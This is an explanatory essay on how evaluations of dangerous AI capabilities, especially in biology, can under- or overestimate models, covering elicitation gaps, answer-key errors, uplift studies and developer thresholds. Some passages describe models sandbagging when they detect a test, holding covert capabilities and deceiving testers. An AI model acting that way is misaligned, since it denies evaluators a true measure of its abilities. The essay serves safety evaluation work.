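A knowledge engineer knew less than the expert but could ask for an explanation. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, can't explain anything in words. It learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had used probes to find many human chess concepts in the program's network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans didn't have.

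They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, because these were likely to involve something it had learned late. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then searched for a direction *v* in its activity such that

*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every move

where *z*⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ is the activity along a worse one. Among the directions that satisfied this, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which favours simple concepts.

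Most of these directions were useless, so the researchers filtered them. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it, which removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then kept only those that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

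Finally, they tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They scored higher on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and lower on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then brought it back to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

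The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who trained on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The test on an earlier version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and that version learned much more from the concept puzzles than from random positions. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture them. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, as Polanyi's medical students learned diagnosis.

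The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also checked whether AlphaZero uses this kind of direction. Strengthening a concept in AlphaZero's activity helped it solve more puzzles on that theme, and the gain was largest for the concepts the method had captured best. The test used concepts humans had already labelled, so it supports the method more than any particular new concept.

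### Abilities that take many steps

Some of AlphaZero's concepts involve plans that take many moves, but Schut and colleagues found them by letting it search through those moves. Detecting a multi-step ability before the model starts using it is much harder. Villuri and colleagues tested this with a maze task. A small model read a list of moves such as "move 3 units left" and had to say whether an ant that followed them would end up at a given point. A probe had an AUC of 0.70 for two or three moves, but only 0.58, close to guessing, for four to six. The model apparently hadn't computed the ant's final position, so there was almost nothing for the probe to detect.

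The same model's accuracy on the logic problems rose from 50 to 90 percent when it could write out its reasoning first. If the extra text lets a model do more computation, as Villuri and colleagues suggest, then some abilities exist only while the model is working through a problem, and a probe that reads its activity beforehand would miss them. Barez and colleagues' warning against treating a probe's failure as proof that the information is absent matters most for these abilities.

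Researchers could probe the model during the attempt instead, but they would already be running the task, and its result is more direct evidence of what the model can do. They would also usually need examples of success to train the probe, which they don't have if the model has never succeeded. Finding the separate pieces of knowledge also doesn't show that a model can put them together. A probe might show that a model can tell a working computer attack from a broken one, but an evaluator still has to let the model try in order to learn whether it can find a flaw, write the attack and recover when the first version fails.

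## What happens when the tests depend on experts' tacit knowledge?

Evaluators can retrain a model or read its internal activity, but they still need human experts to write the questions, mark the answers and judge what a harmful project would take. If those experts leave something out, the test may leave it out too. In 2026 physicists rechecked model answers that had been marked wrong, and found that most of the errors were in the tests or the grading. Biology is harder to check, because no calculation can settle what works at a laboratory bench, and specialists disagree about how much laboratory skill can be written down.

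### Is laboratory skill a barrier to weapons?

One side of this disagreement holds that building a weapon takes much more than information. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this about nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If bomb designers depend on such knowledge, a country can't get all of it from documents, and the knowledge could die out if designers stopped passing it on.

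Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) made a similar argument about biology in *Barriers to bioweapons*. She studied past weapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. One reason, according to the SAU Tech Bookstore description of her later book, is that living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them and behave unpredictably. In a 2024 George Mason University podcast, she argued that AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make biological weapons easy for untrained groups.

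This history is good evidence that money and documents were not enough for large state programmes, but weaker evidence about a small group with a more modest aim. It also doesn't show clearly how much of the difficulty came from a lack of hands-on skill and how much from poor organisation, since the Georgetown article counts both among the obstacles.

The other side points to people who managed without a teacher. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. But they were trained physicists, and they didn't have to build the weapon.

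Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 paper for the RAND Corporation that much of the supposedly tacit skill in biology can be put into words, so a language model could pass it on. One of their examples was a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They also reported that three models from 2024 could accurately describe how to produce a live virus from synthetic DNA. But an accurate description doesn't show that a beginner could follow it.

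Some people think the real obstacle is getting the materials and equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of written questions on hazardous knowledge, argues that outsourcing and laboratory automation may weaken this obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it.

Much of this dispute depends on the words in brackets in MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition. If the knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, a model may already have learned it from scattered sources, and a written test can check for that. A written test will miss knowledge that nobody can write down, but a model can't pass that knowledge on in text either.

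### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity group SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to cover knowledge that people could write down but mostly haven't. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions miss troubleshooting, which draws on what scientists learn in "lab meetings and hallway conversations".

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an older test, ProtocolQA, whose makers changed or removed individual steps in published laboratory protocols. The model has to work out what went wrong. This method only covers steps that somebody has published. For the VCT, by contrast, virologists wrote questions about practical laboratory problems, and other experts reviewed them. Most questions include an image, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

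The original version of the test had 322 questions. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own sub-specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts.

SecureBio released a revised version in July 2026 with 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on those 107 for the company's own model, Beam, and 12 other open models. It also covers three related tests that specialists wrote:

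| Test | Human experts | Best open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% |

(In the last three rows, the human figure is a score that SecureBio says is above the average or median expert's.)

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship, a closed model, was "highly capable" in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct leap.

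It may seem odd that experts get only a fifth of the questions right in their own field. Part of the explanation is the scoring. Each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no others. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, which matches the experts' score. Someone who is right 91 percent of the time would get 52 percent, which was Beam's score. The gap of 31 points between Beam and the experts could therefore come from a difference of only 11 points on each statement. (This assumes that mistakes on different statements are independent, which they probably aren't.)

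The same arithmetic makes the score sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong about 2 percent of statements, about 13 percent of seven-statement questions (1 − 0.98⁷) contain at least one error, and a person who knew everything would lose the marks for those questions.

Experts' low scores could also mean that they disagree with the question's writer. The models' scores are some evidence against this, because the models match the answer key more than twice as often as the experts do. That would be hard to explain if the key mostly recorded individual virologists' opinions.

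But the VCT can include only what virologists managed to write down. A high score is strong evidence that a model has practical knowledge of this kind, but much weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with the model's help.

### Novices in a real laboratory

To measure that, researchers need an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without help from a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

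Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used a harmless virus and together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the classifiers shouldn't have held the participants back.

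The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

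Access to models made no significant difference to the main measure, but there were only nine successes in total, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although the difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among the regular attenders. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. In an analysis added after seeing the data, they estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this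 kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The results don't fit either side of the argument about tacit skill well. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy, which scientists usually learn from a mentor. The researchers therefore expected it to be hard, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a mentor. That supports Brent and McKelvey. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so participants may have learned some of the skill by watching rather than from words.

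Assembling DNA was much harder than expected, partly because it took manual skill and partly because the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could avoid these factual errors even if people learned manual skills no better than before. The trial's main result is therefore weak evidence about current models, since nearly all of the models used were from mid-2025 or earlier and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks.

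The participants may also have failed to get the best out of the models they had. Forty percent of the group with models never uploaded an image, even though much laboratory work depends on looking at things. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. VCT questions are already written in an expert's vocabulary, so the test avoids that difficulty.

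Before the results were in, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of people with access to models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without. Their forecasts were too high for both groups and wrong about the gap between them. Such forecasts matter because evaluators rely on similar judgements when they decide which step of a harmful project to test.

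### When the answer key is wrong

The clearest evidence of mistakes in experts' answers comes from physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less to solve. Some contributors sent results from their notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, contributors altered a problem from a recent paper, so that anyone else would have to find, understand and adapt the original calculation.

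*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90 percent of the 50 problems. When the researchers rechecked the problems it had supposedly got wrong, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions to several of them. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case, which brought its final score to 49 out of 50.

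So most of Astra's apparent failures were the experts' mistakes. This is what we should expect when a very strong model takes a test with a few faulty answers. If a model can solve a share *a* of the problems, and the key is wrong for a share *e* of them, its measured score is roughly

*a* × (1 − *e*)

Errors in an answer key can account for most of a strong model's recorded failures, even if they account for few of a weak model's. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 percent of problems. A model that can solve half the problems scores 45 percent, and only 5 of its 55 failures per hundred problems come from errors in the key. A model that can solve 98 percent scores about 88 percent, and about 10 of its 12 failures come from those errors.

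Astra's one remaining failure also stems partly from what the question left out. The model had to infer an equation from the curve it produced, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the question's author had information the model didn't. The solution also relied on interpreting the question's terms loosely. Two other problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer. A specialist who always uses the same convention may not think to mention it, much as the geologist didn't think to mention glasses.

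The researchers looked again mainly where Astra and the answer key disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both made. Shared mistakes are plausible because some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

A larger audit suggests that the problem is common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists re-graded six widely used physics benchmarks. Faults in the questions or reference answers accounted for 63 percent of the errors they examined, and on two benchmarks the main problem was the grading. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that only 12 of 250 supposedly wrong answers were real physics errors by the model. Leading models had scored as low as 30 percent, and scores rose to as high as 94 percent after the specialists fixed the flawed questions. They fixed some of them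 by adding an assumption needed to give the question a single answer.

None of this shows that the biology tests have equally bad answer keys, but errors in them would be harder to correct. A physicist can redo a calculation, whereas a virologist who doubts an answer about a failed experiment may have to run the experiment. The results on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test are worth investigating, because the five best models in Reflection AI's comparison all scored between 60 and 61 percent. The models may have learned from similar material and have the same gaps, or the answer key may be wrong on many of the questions they missed. If the key is wrong, developers who compare such scores with a risk threshold would be underestimating their models. Specialists could test this by rechecking the answers to the questions that all five models got wrong.

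### What would a harmful plan need?

Experts' omissions can also make a model look more capable than it is. In a small trial run by Reflection AI, 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against 14 things that specialists thought a workable plan should contain.

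The specialists had deliberately left several key items off the list so that it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a plan could get full marks and still lack something essential. A participant who worked out one of the missing items would also get no credit for it. Accidental omissions would have the same effects, and there is reason to expect some, since the surgeons left out most of the decisions in an operation they knew well.

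In this trial the list probably made little difference, because 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The scores are consistent with that, but five hours and ten people per group are not enough to rule out help that a more persistent person could use.

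Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by taking the correct answers from experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI has begun to do this with an exploratory test called Bio-Probe. Seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026 but not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. Because the correct answer comes from what happened in the laboratory, it doesn't depend on whether an expert remembered to mention something.

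OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* takes a related approach with 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because the images scientists choose for publication may leave out the failed and ambiguous results they see every day. Both tests still need experts to choose the experiments and describe them to the model, and those experts could leave out a detail that everyone in their laboratory takes for granted.

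## How far do current evaluations underestimate models?

Nobody has measured an average shortfall. In the best-documented cases, different elicitation or scoring raised one score from 5 to 100 percent and another from 0.21 to 0.51. But a critic picked those cases as bad examples, and all involve models from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 decisions about biological weapons depend largely on experts' judgement, which makes any underestimate harder to spot.

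### What a failed test proves

Suppose an evaluator runs a task 100 times and the model fails every time. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that would make the result only 5 percent likely:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The evaluator can therefore be reasonably confident that the success rate is not much above 3 percent. For any number of tries above about 20, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tries.

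| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 2% success rate fails every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |

An evaluator who stops after 20 tries will see nothing from a 2 percent ability about two times in three.

The limit also applies only to the way the evaluator asked. If the model needs a file that the prompt leaves out, it will fail every try. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has an ability, and a 20 percent chance that some flaw in the set-up would stop the model from showing it. After a long run of failures, the chance that the model has the ability is still about 17 percent (0.2 ÷ 1.2), and more tries won't lower it. Failures in a second set-up, with its own unrelated 20 percent chance of a flaw, would lower it to about 4 percent (0.04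 ÷ 1.04). But if both set-ups lack the same tool, failures in the second add little evidence.

### Malicious users and unforeseen inputs

A test score gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer needs an upper bound to call the model safe. Redwood Research defines elicitation as a way to get that upper bound, and distinguishes two kinds.

*Human-bounding* elicitation estimates an upper limit on what a person could get out of the model. A team of testers stands in for malicious users and tries to get dangerous work from the model with prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. The estimate is believable if the testers are more capable than those users. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the likely lone terrorists combined. The team can't outdo the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published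 methods a terrorist can.

*Generalization-bounding* elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do if something in its real inputs unlocks behaviour that the test didn't. For example, a model that sandbags when it detects a test might stop sandbagging when it sees signs of real use. Hiring more contractors doesn't solve this problem if every prompt they write looks like a test. The developer has to remove the underperformance, usually by training, and then argue that none is left.

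That argument can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, that task has a 50 percent chance of being in the test half, in which case the model was never trained on it directly. Training on human demonstrations can also lower a score, because a model's best strategy may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as people did.

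The second kind of limit is much less secure than the first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

### Published scores that were too low

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected three cases in which the same model got very different scores:

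| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's only AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts |
| Part of RE-Bench, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic got the lower score, METR the higher |

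Stein-Perlman calls such examples "cherry-picked" because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. These examples show how large an error can be, but not how often errors that large occur.

The Meta case is the most extreme. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but the tests it relied on had not ruled them out. In the RE-Bench case, Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24, only 0.03 more than its predecessor. Anthropic's and METR's scores for the older model differed by ten times as much, so anyone who compared scores from different teams could have mistaken a better scaffold for a better model.

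DeepMind's score rose even though the model did no better on a single attempt. If 0.15 had been a plain success rate, eight independent attempts would have raised it to about 0.73. For AI research code, 0.72 is probably closer than 0.15 to what a user would get, since running the code often shows which attempt worked.

Redoing a test doesn't always raise the score. In 2026 Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59, but Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which seems right for changes this small.

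Weak testing of older models can also distort trends. *How good is Mythos?* looked at results from a UK AISI cyber range, a simulated attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of them in the best of its ten attempts. Most of the older results came from fewer attempts or fewer tokens, so the analysis couldn't fit a trend line to the best attempts without making progress look faster than it was.

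The elicitation gap has plausibly shrunk for programming and other work that a computer can check. Developers now train models heavily on such tasks, so an ordinary prompt already draws out much of what a model can do. This argument is weaker for biological research plans, which a computer can't easily check.

### What would change the company's mind?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies did not explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3, which did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats, but didn't say what score would mean they already could. DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison.

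Stein-Perlman also criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a 10 percent success rate could probably be raised a lot with little effort. Even that rule would miss a model with a 10 percent success rate about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10).

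Anthropic's report noted that its RE-Bench scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, perhaps for a good reason, and thought the company should have explained why. One reader defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that existing tests don't require a model to remember things for long or to keep learning, so a high score is weaker evidence of ability to do real work than it seems.

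By 2026 Anthropic was explaining more, and the Mythos 5.1 card lists in advance which results would be "notable" on tests about known biological weapons. The mark was 0.80 for two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the mark was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed CB-1, its lower biology threshold, which covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. The company already treated earlier models as having crossed it.

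### The decision about novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

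Much of the evidence came from small panels. Biologists gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped. On the same scale, two of three chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The chemists' median score is 3 and their average is 2, so the choice of summary changes the result by a full point.

An exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to write a plan. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely made up for their lack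 of expertise. This result is hard to reconcile with a confident statement that the model can't replace specialists, although an exercise on crops with five teams is only limited evidence about designing a weapon.

Some of the weaknesses may also have come from the testing. The red-team panels mostly used a helpful-only version, but even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic adds that overconfidence may have been worse in this version than in the released one. In an automated test on designing RNA sequences, the model was limited to one million tokens for a task that human participants were told to finish in two to three hours. UK AISI based its estimate for hacking tasks of similar length on 2.5 million tokens. Biology tasks may need fewer, but a run with a higher limit could easily have shown whether the limit lowered the score.

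In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also put the model below CB-2, because it had not improved on several of the weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1. The company reached the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams had 16 hours to write a report, with the model's help, on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

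The time saved had nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, and Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint a year and a half earlier. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2, because a modest improvement was unlikely to have made the difference, but is not convinced that this kind of testing will catch the change in advance if somebody works out how to get around the ways these models fail.

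The results give that doubt some support, because the teams reported significant operational problems that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model. Under METR's classification, many of these would be spurious failures, which evaluators should fix before trusting a low score.

The wording of the threshold matters too. Anthropic updated its definition in August 2026, and Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model that helped in another way, such as by making it easy to try thousands of mediocre designs, might never count as crossing the threshold. Better elicitation would not correct this, because evaluators would be measuring the wrong capability.

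### Margins, retests and outside evaluators

A developer who expects to underestimate a model can act before its score reaches the danger level. If a score of *T* would be dangerous and better elicitation could add up to *g*, the developer should add safeguards at *T* − *g*. With a danger level of 0.70 and a possible gap of 0.10, the trigger would be 0.60. A gap of 0.30, as large as the one between Anthropic's and METR's scores on RE-Bench, would lower the trigger to 0.40. With a gap as large as the one in Meta's case, almost any score would trigger safeguards.

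A developer can also leave a margin without estimating *g*. Anthropic restricted access to some biology research abilities in Mythos 5.1 even though it had decided the model was below CB-2. If that decision was wrong, at least some protection was already in place. This kind of margin is probably more useful when the threshold depends on judgement, because there is no score to subtract from.

Elicitation methods improve after a model is released, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation whenever scaffolds or training methods advance. Retesting works only while the model stays on the developer's own secure servers, because the developer can then still restrict or withdraw it. Once the weights are published, the developer can't recall the copies, even if a later test reveals a danger.

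Outside evaluators can find mistakes that a developer has missed or has reason to overlook, but their access is often limited. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. The agreement was unpaid, and METR had ordinary programming access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For its broader view, METR refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

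Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report and published two versions of its review. The first, which METR recommends, covers the report as METR received it, and the second anticipates Anthropic's changes. Publishing both lets readers see what changed after METR commented. Neither review covered biology. Outside specialists took part in the biology tests on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic didn't publish a separate outside verdict on the CB-2 decision.

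The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to at least state-of-the-art elicitation for their most advanced models. This elicitation must match what the relevant malicious users could manage and the tools that people are expected to use. The requirement to match malicious users is close to Redwood's human-bounding elicitation. Signatories must also allow for under-elicitation when they set safety margins and, in most cases, use independent outside evaluators. They must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a company has done this.

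### When strong elicitation overstates the danger

Very skilled elicitation can produce a higher score than real users would achieve. Anthropic's red-teamers included specialists who knew how to challenge the model. Users like these usually caught its errors, such as guessed doses and quantities wrong by a factor of ten, while less knowledgeable users carried the errors forward. Even scientifically trained staff at Anthropic found they had to use their own expertise to word questions in a way that got useful answers.

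Planning laboratory work is also easier than doing it. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the other group would be about 34 percent. But in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, access to models didn't significantly change how many novices finished the core tasks. The two studies tested different people and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only the first would probably have expected a larger effect in the second.

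Automatic grading can also underestimate models. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The grader may reject some designs that would produce a working virus, though it may also pass some that never would. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

Overestimating a model's capabilities does harm, because safeguards that block weapons research also get in the way of legitimate biologists. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 acknowledges a similar problem in cybersecurity, where the company widened its margin against attempts to bypass the safeguards while it worked on reducing false alarms. But an overestimate is usually easier to correct than an underestimate, because people complain when safeguards block their work.

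Developers would resolve much of this conflict by publishing two results for each test: one with the strongest elicitation they could manage, and one with the elicitation they would expect from the kind of user they are worried about. The first would help with decisions about a well-funded team, and the second with decisions about an amateur. The gap between the two results would also show how much the danger depends on the user's skill, which can change quickly once someone publishes a good scaffold.
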